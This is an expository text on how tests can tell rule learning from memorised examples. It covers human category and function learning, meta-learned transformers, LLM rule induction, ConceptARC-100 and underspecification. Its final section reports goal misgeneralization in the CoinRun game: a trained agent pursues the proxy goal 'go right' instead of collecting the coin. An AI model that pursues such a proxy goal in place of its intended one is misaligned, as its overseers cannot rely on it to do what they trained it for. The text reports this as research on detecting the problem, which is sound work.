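| lonsing | no answer | animal |
| lonsint | plant | animal |

Someone who calls "lonsint" a plant is showing *rule-based generalisation*, answering by the feature the rule names, whatever else the new case resembles. Someone who calls it an animal is showing *exemplar-based generalisation*, answering by similarity to remembered examples. Both kinds of learner can get every training word right, so only the second stage can tell them apart.

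### Six ways to divide eight objects

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins got evidence from the training stage too. In 1961 they taught people to divide eight objects into two categories of four. The objects had three features with two values each, like the blocks in the previous section. There are 70 ways to make such a division, but *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains that only six of them differ in structure. The others are the same six with the features exchanged. For example, "red versus blue" and "large versus small" have the same structure.

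Shepard and his colleagues tested only six people. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (1994). Each student learned two of the six types. Training continued until the student classified four successive runs of eight objects without an error or reached 400 trials. The table describes the six types in terms of the blocks and gives the average number of trials in the replication.

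| Type | Blocks in the first category | Trials to learn |
|---|---|---|
| I | All the red blocks | 44 |
| II | Red squares and blue rounds | 85 |
| III | The red blocks, except that the large red round block and the large blue square block change places | 122 |
| IV | Blocks with at least two of the features large, red and square | 127 |
| V | The red blocks, except that the small red round block and the small blue round block change places | 134 |
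| VI | Blocks with exactly one or all three of the features large, red and square | over 190 |

The order of difficulty was the same as in 1961. Type I was easiest, then Type II, then Types III to V, which did not differ significantly, and then Type VI. Not counting the final 32 trials, which were the errorless run, students typically needed about a dozen trials to work out Type I.

If people simply memorised the objects, they should find all six types equally hard, because each type has eight objects and eight labels to remember. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* notes that researchers often take the differences in difficulty as a sign that people form a more abstract idea of what separates the categories.

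A memoriser who also extended each label to similar objects would find some types harder than others, but not in the same order as people do. Each block has three close neighbours that differ from it in one feature. Two of the three belong to the other category in Type II, compared with an average of half in Types III and IV. Similar blocks are therefore more misleading in Type II, yet people learn it faster. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn to attend to the two features that matter in Type II, whereas in Types III to V they have to keep track of all three.

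Supporters of exemplar theories replied that a learner can attend selectively to features without learning a rule. John Kruschke's model *ALCOVE* stores every training object and classifies a new one by its similarity to all of them. For the blocks, the similarity of two objects is

exp(−c(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃)).

Each d is 1 if the objects differ in that feature and 0 if they match, each a is the attention weight on that feature, and c sets how quickly similarity falls. If c is 6 and the attention weight on size is 0.5, a difference in size cuts the similarity to about 5% (e^−3). If the weight on size is zero, a difference in size has no effect.

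ALCOVE starts with equal attention to all features and adjusts it after errors. In Type II, its attention to size falls, so it treats a large red square and a small red square as almost the same object, and its eight stored examples work like four. In Type I they work like two. In Type VI every feature matters, so the model can't ignore any of them. Nosofsky and colleagues found that ALCOVE accounted for 95.5% of the variation in people's error rates. When they switched off its attention learning, this fell to 85.3%, and the model wrongly predicted that Type II would be harder than Types III and IV.

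The order of difficulty is therefore evidence against rote memory and against generalising by overall resemblance, but it does not show that people learn a rule. The distinction between rules and exemplars is also less clear here, because once ALCOVE's attention weight is all on colour, it gives the same answer as the rule "red" for every block. Judged by its output, it has identified the rule, even though it contains only stored examples.

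The speed of the change during learning may be better evidence. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* examined the point at which people master a rule, when their performance often jumps from near chance to near perfect. ALCOVE changes its weights gradually, and none of the 8,960 combinations of settings tested reproduced the jump. In *Pigeon category learning*, Navarro (2019) trained pigeons on Shepard's tasks, found that they did poorly on Type II, and concluded that pigeons, like monkeys, show no sign of using rules on these tasks.

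### Testing outside the trained range

When the answers are numbers instead of categories, memory and rules can be much easier to tell apart. In *function learning*, people learn to predict one quantity from another. The experimenter trains them on a limited range of inputs, then tests them on new inputs inside the range (*interpolation*) and outside it (*extrapolation*). A learner who answers with the output of the most similar training input will do well inside the range, but outside it will keep giving the output from the edge of the range, so a graph of the answers will go flat.

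DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained 108 students to predict how much arousal a given amount of a drug would cause. The amounts could run from 0 to 100, but the 200 training trials used only amounts from 30 to 70. A third of the students learned a straight line, a third an exponential curve, and a third an inverted U with the formula

y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12.

By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 on a response scale of 250 units. It was only slightly higher, at 3.2, on new inputs inside the training range. Outside the range, every student who had learned the line or the exponential curve continued in the right direction. Of the 36 students who had learned the inverted U, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five only at the low end, and two at neither. These two gave flat responses near the outputs they had learned, as a simple memoriser would. Their training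 scores and their answers inside the range would not have distinguished them from the students who extrapolated.

The other 29 did not follow the formula either. Their predictions at the two extremes averaged about 63 and 81, far below the lowest training output of about 177 but well above the true value of about 2. A straight line that continues the curve's slope from the edge of the training range would reach about 77. DeLosh and colleagues proposed a model that stores the training pairs, as an exemplar model does, but draws a straight line through nearby pairs to predict outputs for inputs outside the training range. This hybrid fitted the results better than two models that learn a formula and one that only stores associations.

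The researchers also varied the number of different training pairs, giving some students 8 pairs repeated 25 times and others 50 pairs repeated 4 times. They had thought a small set might encourage memorising and a large one learning a rule, but the number of pairs had no reliable effect on extrapolation.

McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, asked whether the people who extrapolate are a distinct kind of learner. They used a V-shaped function, which Herzog and Goldwater later used as well, in a story about an organism from Mars. For an input x, the output is

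229.2 − 2.197x, if x is below 100; −210 + 2.197x, if x is above 100.

In Herzog and Goldwater's version, the training inputs were odd numbers from 80 to 120, so no correct output was higher than about 54. The test included inputs as low as 50 and as high as 150, and the correct output at both extremes is nearly 120. McDaniel and colleagues found that people who had done equally well in training split into two groups. Both could predict outputs for new inputs inside the training range, but outside it only one group predicted higher outputs, while the other stayed within the outputs they had already seen.

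People who extrapolated the V also tended to find the rule in an unrelated concept-learning task. Later work by McDaniel's group compared the two kinds of learner in university courses. The two groups did equally well on exam questions about material they had already seen, but the rule learners did better on questions that required applying it to something new. Herzog and Goldwater gave 96 people five tasks that separate rules from exemplars, along with three tests of working memory. The results fitted a general tendency towards one strategy or the other, and this tendency was unrelated to working memory. Working memory was an obvious rival explanation, because finding a rule might depend on holding several examples in mind at once.

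Yet errors outside the range do not always mean that someone has memorised the examples. Some people who learn the V extrapolate it as a zigzag that keeps rising and falling, which is a rival rule. They would look like failures if the experimenter measured only how far their answers were from the V, so Herzog and Goldwater also measured how far the answers were from the zigzag.

Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, found another reason for caution. They gave 511 people figures for a colony of bacteria that shrank faster and faster, and asked them to predict later figures and to choose which of six graphs best described the process. More than a third of those whose poor predictions would have classed them as exemplar learners chose the graph with the right shape and slope, compared with the one in six expected from random guessing. A second experiment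 ruled out the possibility that the right graph was simply easier to guess. So a person can learn a rule at least roughly, well enough to know the shape of its curve, and still be unable to calculate the next value.

### Following a rule and being swayed by resemblance

Scott Allen and Lee Brooks showed in 1991 that resemblance to earlier examples can affect even people who know the rule perfectly. They told people how to sort drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". An animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. People practised the rule repeatedly on a small set of animals, then classified new ones.

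Suppose one of the practice animals had long legs and spots but a rounded body, which made it a builder. A new animal that looks the same but has no spots has only one of the three features, so the rule makes it a digger. Allen and Brooks compared new animals like this with others that closely resembled a practice animal from the same category. People were slower and made more errors when the resemblance pointed to the wrong category. Both kinds of animal were new and followed the same rule, so neither unfamiliarity nor the difficulty of the rule can easily explain the difference.

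The letter-string test needs a similar comparison. Someone who calls "lonsint" an animal may know the rule about final letters but have remembered "lonsink" too quickly to apply it. The effect also depends on the materials. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* found that overall resemblance to an old item was not enough to produce it. A review, *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, concluded that the evidence supports neither theory exclusively, and that people rely on rules when the items are easily confused and on exemplars when they are distinct. A designer who gives people a few memorable examples may therefore encourage them to answer from memory.

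### When infants choose the narrower rule

The examples can also fit two rules, one narrower than the other. LouAnn Gerken tested this in 2006 with nine-month-old infants, who listened to strings of three syllables. One group heard strings such as "leledi", "wiwije", "jijili" and "dedewe", in which the first syllable repeats and a different one follows. Another group heard "leledi", "wiwidi", "jijidi" and "dededi". These strings also have a repeated first syllable, but they all end in "di". (Other infants heard strings in which the first and last syllables matched, so that a general liking for one pattern could not explain the results.)

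Infants cannot state a rule or choose between labels, so Gerken measured how long they listened to new strings that followed the pattern and new strings that broke it. A difference in listening time would mean that they could tell the two apart. When the syllables were completely new, as in "popoga" and "pogapo", only the infants who had heard varied endings told the strings apart.

In a second experiment, Gerken had infants listen to the same "di" strings, then tested them on new strings that kept the "di", such as "popodi" and "podipo". These infants distinguished the two patterns, so they had generalised to new strings, but only as far as a narrower rule that includes "di". The first result alone could have been explained by infants only remembering the strings they had heard.

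The size principle from the number game would predict this, since every string these infants heard ended in "di". The result also means that an experimenter can't tell from one failed transfer test whether a learner has memorised the examples or found a narrower rule. The experimenter needs at least two kinds of new case, one that fits both the narrower and the broader rule and one that fits only the broader rule.

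### Learning invented instructions

Most of these experiments involve a single rule. In language, people also have to combine rules. For example, a child who has just learned "skip" can then understand "skip backwards". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability and so cannot be good models of the mind. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested people and a network on the same small invented language.

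Its instructions produce rows of coloured circles. Four words each stand for one colour, so "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. The other three words do something to the words around them:

| Instruction | Output | What the function word does |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | red red red | repeats the preceding colour three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | alternates the two colours |
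| dax kiki lug | blue red | reverses the order of the two parts |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green | "kiki" reverses the result of "wif blicket dax" and "lug" |

People saw 14 examples and then responded to 10 new instructions. The examples stayed on the screen, so nobody could fail because they had forgotten one. Lake and Baroni excluded five of the 30 participants for failing attention checks, and discarded answers when the person had not first reproduced the relevant examples. The remaining 25 participants gave exactly the right output 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the correct output was longer than any in the examples.

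The errors also followed patterns. In 24.4% of them, people gave one circle for each word, as if every word stood for a colour. In 23.3% of the errors with "kiki", they kept the colours in the order of the words instead of reversing them. Lake and Baroni then asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Of these, 18 gave one circle per word, 23 kept the order of the words, and 27 gave a different output to each instruction. So at least some of the errors came from biases that people had before they saw any examples.

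The network was a small transformer, the general type used in large language models, with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it by *meta-learning*, in which a network practises on many small learning problems to get better at learning new ones. The training consisted of 100,000 practice problems, each with its own randomly generated language, examples and questions. In the test, the network had to learn the new language in context, from the same 14 examples.

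The best of ten training runs produced a network that got every test instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled its answers according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure. It made the same kinds of error as people, but in different proportions. One-circle-per-word answers made up 56.3% of its errors, more than twice the human share.

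These similarities are weaker evidence about the human mind than they may appear. To model human behaviour, the researchers sometimes replaced the correct answer in training with a human-like mistake, about as often as people had made such mistakes. A network trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. A program with the correct rules built in, and with the same biases added to its errors, predicted them about as well as the main network. We therefore cannot tell from the 10 test instructions whether people are more like the program or the network, though the network did predict people's guesses better when there were no examples.

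Another objection is that the network generalises only in some ways. SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands into actions, includes a test where the model sees only one example of "jump" in training and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, and meta-learning reduced that to 0.22%. But the meta-trained network got everything wrong in the SCAN test that requires longer outputs than those in training. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the new problem is similar to the practice problems, even if the question is unlike the examples that come with it. They add that their training procedure is not a plausible account of how children learn.

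The practice problems give the network most of its inductive bias, so its behaviour depends on who writes them. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 2 to generate category-learning problems for practice, aiming to get a bias from the kinds of problem people might meet in life. It then compared the resulting learner with Nosofsky's data on the six types. Another approach is to estimate the bias from people's answers. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) did this for both Shepard's categories and Lake and Baroni's instructions. For the categories, a model fitted to one study of 113 adults could also predict results from a different study. Such a model is useful for predicting people's answers, but it cannot explain where people got their bias.

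### Language models on the same rules

Large language models allow a different comparison, because their builders did not train them specifically to learn artificial concepts. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used 112 rules for which Steven Piantadosi and colleagues had already collected human data. For each rule, the learner has to work out what makes an object "wudsy" from 25 sets of one to five objects, or about 75 objects in total. The objects come in three sizes, three colours and three shapes. The learner labels the objects in each set, then sees the correct labels. The models received the same sets as text, with the earlier labels included in the prompt.

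For 34 of the rules, the answer depends only on the object itself, as in "circle or blue". The other 78 require the learner to consider the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when the learner has seen most of the evidence.

| Learner | Rules about the object itself | Rules about the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
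| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's much smaller Gemma 7B therefore performed about as well as people. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The results may also depend on the prompt, since an earlier study found that GPT-4 did much worse than people on the same task.

It is less clear whether the scores show that anyone learned the rules. There are only 27 kinds of object, and a learner has seen about 56 labelled objects before the last quarter begins. If those objects were chosen at random, they would include about 88% of the kinds. For rules about the object itself, a learner who only memorized those labels and guessed the rest would be right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than people were. Memorizing single objects would not work for the other 78 rules, because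 the same object can be wudsy in one set and not in another. But on those rules GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 70.9% on a shorter version of the task, which makes GPT-4's 73.7% less impressive.

Loo and colleagues agree that accuracy alone is not enough, so they also asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. Its labels matched its stated rule about 96% of the time, which suggests that the stated rules were closely related to whatever produced the labels. Yet its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44% of the rules about the object itself, and for none of the other rules. When the true rule was "the only blue circle in the set", it gave "small blue circle", which agreed with 98% of the labels it had seen. It tended to join features with "and" and "or", and to add more as new examples arrived. People may do something similar, but when Piantadosi and colleagues asked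 people to describe their rules, the descriptions were generally too vague to compare with GPT-4's.

Loo and colleagues also compared the course of learning in Gemma and in people, instead of the final score. They adjusted some of Gemma's weights so that its probability of answering "wudsy" matched the proportion of people who gave that answer, then tested it on new sequences of objects. The adjusted model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the best model with built-in logical operations. Its accuracy often dropped at the same objects as people's did, as it would if both had been following the same wrong rule until then. A version adjusted to give correct answers was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so learning the rules well does not fully explain the close match.

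The model had been adjusted on human answers for all 112 rules, however, and might have learned to match people on each rule separately. Loo and colleagues therefore left 20 rules out of the adjustment and found that the fit to people's answers on those rules was not significantly worse. The 20 rules used the same features and operations as the other 92. On two rules of a different kind, about whether an object has the majority or the minority colour in its set, the adjusted model behaved almost exactly like the original. Adjusting it on people's answers to the minority rule helped only slightly with the majority rule, raising the share of variation in people's answers it accounted for from zero to 22%.

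## Choosing test inputs on which rival rules disagree

A set whose only blue circle is large would have exposed GPT-4's rule, "small blue circle", as wrong. A tester who can guess which wrong rules a learner might adopt can include inputs like this.

The tester first writes down the intended rule and the domain it covers, then lists plausible rivals and checks that each one fits every example. Next, the tester looks for inputs on which the rules give different outputs, and decides how to score answers before seeing any. Suppose the intended rule is "give the largest number in the list", and the learner sees the three examples in the middle columns.

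| Rule | 3, 1, 7 | 2, 9 | 4, 5, 8 | Test: 8, 10, 9, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest number | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| The last number | 7 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| The first number above 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| The number with the largest first digit | 7 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

Each of the four rules gives a different output for the test list, so a wrong answer also suggests which rival the learner followed. The last rule, though it may look odd, produces the same mistake as a computer that sorts numbers as text and puts 10 before 9.

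Many rival rules come from accidental patterns in the examples. Here the largest number always comes last, and no number has two digits. The tester can predict other rivals from knowledge of the learner. A model that reads an ARC grid as digits may use the order of the colour numbers, and an infant who has heard only strings ending in "di" may learn that strings must end in "di". A small trial run can reveal more, since learners' wrong answers show which rules they use.

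If the tester can write the rules as programs, a computer can run them on thousands of inputs and keep the inputs on which their outputs differ. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used this check to look for duplicates among 1,600 puzzles they had generated as programs. They ran pairs of programs on each other's inputs, and a single disagreement proved that two programs were different. They replaced the five pairs that agreed on every input tried, although this agreement could not prove that the programs were the same.

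A tester should fix the scoring before seeing the answers, because afterwards it is always possible to find some rule that fits them. The plan should specify how many tries the learner gets, whether an almost correct answer counts, and which answer each rival rule predicts. It should also allow for answers that match none of the rules. For example, a learner that answers 29 to the test list may have added up the numbers. The tester had not listed that rule, so checking it requires a new input.

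### How long a wrong rule survives random tests

If the tester instead picks inputs at random, the calculation is the same as for random examples. If a rival rule agrees with the intended rule on a share a of the inputs, a learner who follows the rival rule will pass n independent tests with probability a^n.

| Share of inputs on which the rules agree | Passes 3 tests | Passes 10 tests | Tests needed to bring this below 5% |
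|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

If the learner applies its rule without slips, one discriminating input exposes any of these rivals. Even if slips are possible, one answer is strong evidence. Suppose a learner with the intended rule answers correctly 95% of the time, while a learner with the rival rule gets a discriminating input right by accident 5% of the time. One correct answer to such an input then multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by 19, and two multiply them by 361. If the rival agrees with the intended rule on 90% of random inputs, three correct answers to random inputs multiply the odds by only about 1.35.

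When the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a learner is much more likely to be right by accident. A learner who guesses will be right on half of the discriminating inputs on average, so the tester needs at least five of them to bring the chance of a perfect score by guessing below 5%.

Random inputs remain useful because the tester's list of rivals is never complete. Any rule that is wrong on at least a tenth of the inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 random tests, even if the tester never thought of it. Inputs on which the rivals disagree can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the rule. The list 8, 10, 9, 2 is longer than any of the examples and contains a two-digit number. If a learner fails on it, the tester should also try 8, 9, 2, 10, which has the same numbers with the largest last. A learner that followed "the last number" will get the second list right. If the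 learner fails on both, the length or the two-digit number may be the problem.

### Equal scores on held-out data

An ordinary held-out test also uses random inputs, so a model with a rival rule can score very well on it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores.

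Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, an infected person passes on the disease at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.45 and D is 4. But at the peak, about 30% of the population would be infected with the first disease, and about 12% with the second. A case count from near the peak would therefore help distinguish them, but more early counts would not.

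D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On held-out photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the held-out photographs were heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread means that copies with nearly identical scores had learned to classify images in different ways, whereas the lower average might only mean that pixelated photographs are hard to classify. The copies' scores on the original held-out photographs gave little indication of which would classify the pixelated ones best.

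The same thing happened with models for medical use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital with that camera might get a better or worse model by chance. So a test result applies to the particular model tested. A developer who retrains the model, even with the same data and settings, has to repeat the test.

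Some held-out tests even favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. This is a *shortcut*, a rival rule that relies on an incidental feature and fails when that feature changes. Using the ink would improve the classifier's score on held-out photographs that showed it, but would not help with patients whom no doctor had yet examined.

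A *contrastive* test can reveal a shortcut by changing one feature of an input and leaving the rest alone. D'Amour and colleagues had language models rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". A model that doesn't rely on stereotypes about jobs should give the two pairs equal ratings. The 100 models they compared were about equally accurate on the standard test, but the correlation between their ratings and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

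### Rules and resemblance in neural networks

The word-sorting experiment in the previous section used discriminating inputs to separate people who had learned a rule from people who relied on resemblance. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapted this kind of design for neural networks. In its illustration, green objects are "daxes", purple objects are "feps", and shape is irrelevant. The learner sees one of three training sets and then must name a green circle.

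| Training set | Objects in training | Learner who uses the simplest rule | Learner who uses resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | dax or fep | dax or fep |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | dax or fep |

Only partial exposure separates the two kinds of learner. The purple diamond shows that diamonds can be feps, so a learner looking for a rule can rule out shape and rely on colour. A learner who compares objects finds the green circle equally similar to the purple circle and the green diamond.

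The other two training sets are controls. The cue-conflict set tests whether the learner finds one feature easier to use than the other, and the zero-shot set tests whether it has learned the relevant feature at all. Dasgupta and colleagues measured reliance on resemblance by subtracting accuracy after partial exposure from accuracy in the zero-shot condition. A learner that follows the rule should be equally accurate in both conditions and score zero.

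They applied this to a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network was 84% accurate on reviews that did. When the word had appeared in training only in reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%, well below chance. Under cue conflict, accuracy was 19.7%, so the word was also easier for the network to learn than the sentiment. The researchers had excluded any network that scored under 80% on held-out reviews of the kind it was trained on, so an ordinary test would not have revealed these failures.

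The result also means that more varied data can make a network generalise worse. In one experiment, a network learned to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities and was tested on blond men, whom it had not seen in training. It was right 75% of the time when its training photographs included no blond women, but only 60% when they did. Another mixture with the same correlation between hair colour and sex did not cause this drop, so the strength of the correlation does not fully explain it. A tester who varies the examples therefore needs to consider which combinations of features the learner will see.

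*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used partial exposure to compare learning during training with learning from a prompt. When a small transformer learned the examples during training, it always followed the one feature that predicted the label. When it got similar examples in its prompt, it chose each of the two labels about half the time, as a learner relying on resemblance would. The earlier training that taught it to learn from prompts had not favoured either strategy.

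By contrast, the in-context answers of a language model with 70 billion parameters followed the predictive feature more often than resemblance alone would explain, though not always. Smaller language models did so less, and one with a billion parameters relied almost entirely on resemblance. Chan and colleagues suggested that large models learn to favor rules from language, which is full of them. To show that training could have this effect, they trained a small transformer on prompts that could only be solved with a rule, after which it used rules in context too. Learning from a prompt therefore need not rely on resemblance, though this result does not establish that language had the same effect on the large model.

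Later work complicates this contrast. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers that learned to continue sequences from a limited number of random processes. A network that has memorised those processes can identify which one produced a sequence and use its probabilities. A network that has learned a general method estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself, so it can also handle a process it was not trained on. With an intermediate number of training processes, a network could first approach the general method and then move towards memorising as training continued. A test's result can therefore depend on when in training the test is run. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares how much a model can store through further training and through its prompt. Further training has to fit new information into the same weights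 that hold everything learned earlier, while a model builds its memory of a prompt afresh each time. Capacity alone doesn't determine whether the model will use the information as a rule or as a set of examples.

### Ten test inputs for every puzzle

Most of the original ARC puzzles had only one test input. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, pointed out that a correct answer might come from a strategy that happens to work on that input. They wrote ten tasks by hand for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and gave each task three test inputs. They doubted that a program could produce interesting variations on a concept without understanding it. At the time, people got between 83% and 97% of the inputs right, depending on the concept, while GPT-4 got between 3% and 33%.

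Mondorf and colleagues have since generated such tasks with a program, although people built its components and reviewed its output. Each task combines a grid layout, a selector that picks out objects, and an action applied to them. For example, the layout might have markers inside and around a hollow rectangle, with the selector picking those inside and the action turning them green. The resulting benchmark, ConceptARC-100, has 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Every task has three examples and ten test inputs.

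The researchers tested eight open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which work through a problem in text before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best, answering 63.48% of the test inputs correctly, followed by Google's Gemma 4 31B with 58.00%. Qwen3.5-27B did well on tasks about the centre of a grid (83.27%) but much worse on those about order (40.27%) or counting (33.30%). The results are very different when the ten inputs for each task are considered together.

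| Qwen3.5-27B | Observed | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten inputs right | 93.21% of tasks | over 99.9% |
| All ten inputs right | 23.17% of tasks | 1.1% |

The expected figures assume that the model has a 63.48% chance of getting each input right, whatever the task. It would then almost never get all ten right (0.6348^10) or all ten wrong. It actually did both far more often, so its successes cluster by task.

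We would expect this if the model found the intended rule in only some tasks, but it could also happen if the model found every rule and some were harder to apply. Suppose it misapplied the rules on 5% of the inputs in half of the tasks and on 68% in the other half. Its overall accuracy would be 63.5%, and it would still get all ten inputs right in about 30% of tasks. Getting all ten right doesn't prove that the model has the intended rule either. The same program produces the examples and the test inputs, without selecting inputs to expose particular rivals, so a rival that agrees with the intended rule on 90% of the inputs the program generates has a 35% chance of passing all ten.

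The 23.17% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of tasks in which the model found the rule. The model's errors would be more informative. A model following a rival rule should give the wrong outputs that rule predicts, and repeat them if asked again, while a model making slips should produce more varied errors. Because each task is a program, a tester can generate as many new inputs as needed to compare these patterns, including ones on which a suspected rival gives the wrong output.

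A low score might also mean that the tasks were unfair. Two reviewers independently checked every task in turn. The first found inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of the tasks, which the researchers corrected. The second accepted all but four of the 1,600 tasks, and the researchers revised those four. A task can be unambiguous only in the sense that a person would find one rule much more natural than the others that fit. In 68.88% of tasks, each of the ten test inputs had a correct answer from at least one model, so at least that many tasks were solvable, far more than the best model solved in full. The evidence that the remaining 31% are solvable comes from the reviewers.

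Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, VARC, on the tasks from scratch. With three examples per task, it got 17.59% of the test inputs right and fully solved 2% of the tasks. With 24, it got 77.4% right and fully solved 58.3%, more than any of the large models. The researchers conclude that the number of examples was an important limit on performance. Additional examples eliminate rival rules, but they also make a test input more likely to closely resemble something the network has seen, so better rule-finding may not explain all of the improvement. The comparison with the large models is also uneven, because they saw only three examples per task and learned from them in context.

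All eight large models scored higher on the older ConceptARC tasks than on the new ones, averaging 54.39% compared with 31.18%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.67% on the older tasks. Those tasks have been public since 2023, and Mondorf and colleagues judged the new ones to be no harder, so some models may have been trained on the older tasks. But the format also changed, which could account for part of the drop in Qwen3.5-27B's counting score from 91.11% to 33.30%. The solver usually shows a count as separate bars in the older tasks, while in the new ones it draws stripes over the input grid.

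Finally, the researchers recorded each model's internal activity after it had read the third example. They then calculated how often two tasks with the same action produced more similar activity than two tasks with different actions, where chance would be 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, this reached 73.4% in the middle layers, and it was still 71.6% when they compared only tasks that looked alike. This activity therefore reflects something about the kind of transformation, beyond the appearance of the grids.

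But a rule also has a selector, which determines the objects to act on, and the selector scored only 57.7% in the same layer. Rival rules often share an action and differ in the selector, as when Gemini deleted the first two shapes in order of size instead of the top and bottom ones. Mondorf and colleagues also note that the evidence is correlational. They have not shown that a model uses these groupings when it produces an answer, which would require changing the internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes.

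### Slips on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make mistakes when there is no hidden rule to find. It used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, three members of each family change the wording, objects or layout of the first.

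The best five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right over repeated tries and across the whole family, their average fell to 85.8%, and the highest score was 92.4%, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%. So they could answer the questions, but not reliably, and some of the failures to get all ten inputs right in ConceptARC-100 may have a similar cause.

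These figures do not give a slip rate for easy questions in general, because the researchers selected for difficulty. They kept a first question for a family only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions of visual perception, so the figures are weak evidence about errors with grids written as text. A designer who needs a slip rate for a particular test can measure it by telling the learner the rule in words and asking it to apply the rule to the same inputs. If the learner fails as often as before, the difficulty lies in carrying out the rule. If it now gets nearly everything right, it probably had not found the rule from the examples.

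When a model gives different answers to the same question, it has probably misapplied its rule, since the rule presumably hasn't changed between tries. When it is always right on one version of a question and always wrong on another, it may be using a rule that depends on the feature that changed.

### Testing trained behaviour

The same procedure works when the learner is an agent and the rule is a way of behaving. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The rewards are the examples, and more than one goal may fit them.

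Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every level. Training on many varied levels therefore could not distinguish the two rules. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

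The agent could still avoid enemies and jump over obstacles, so it had not simply broken down in an unfamiliar situation. The researchers counted how often it died or got stuck separately from how often it reached the end without the coin. They also tested another rival rule, that the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin, and the results favoured "go right".

Some levels with a moved coin don't distinguish between the rival rules, because an agent running to the right may hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible to the agent. A score on such a test means little unless the tester knows what a learner with the rival rule would have scored. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could be because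 the standard agent was better at staying alive.

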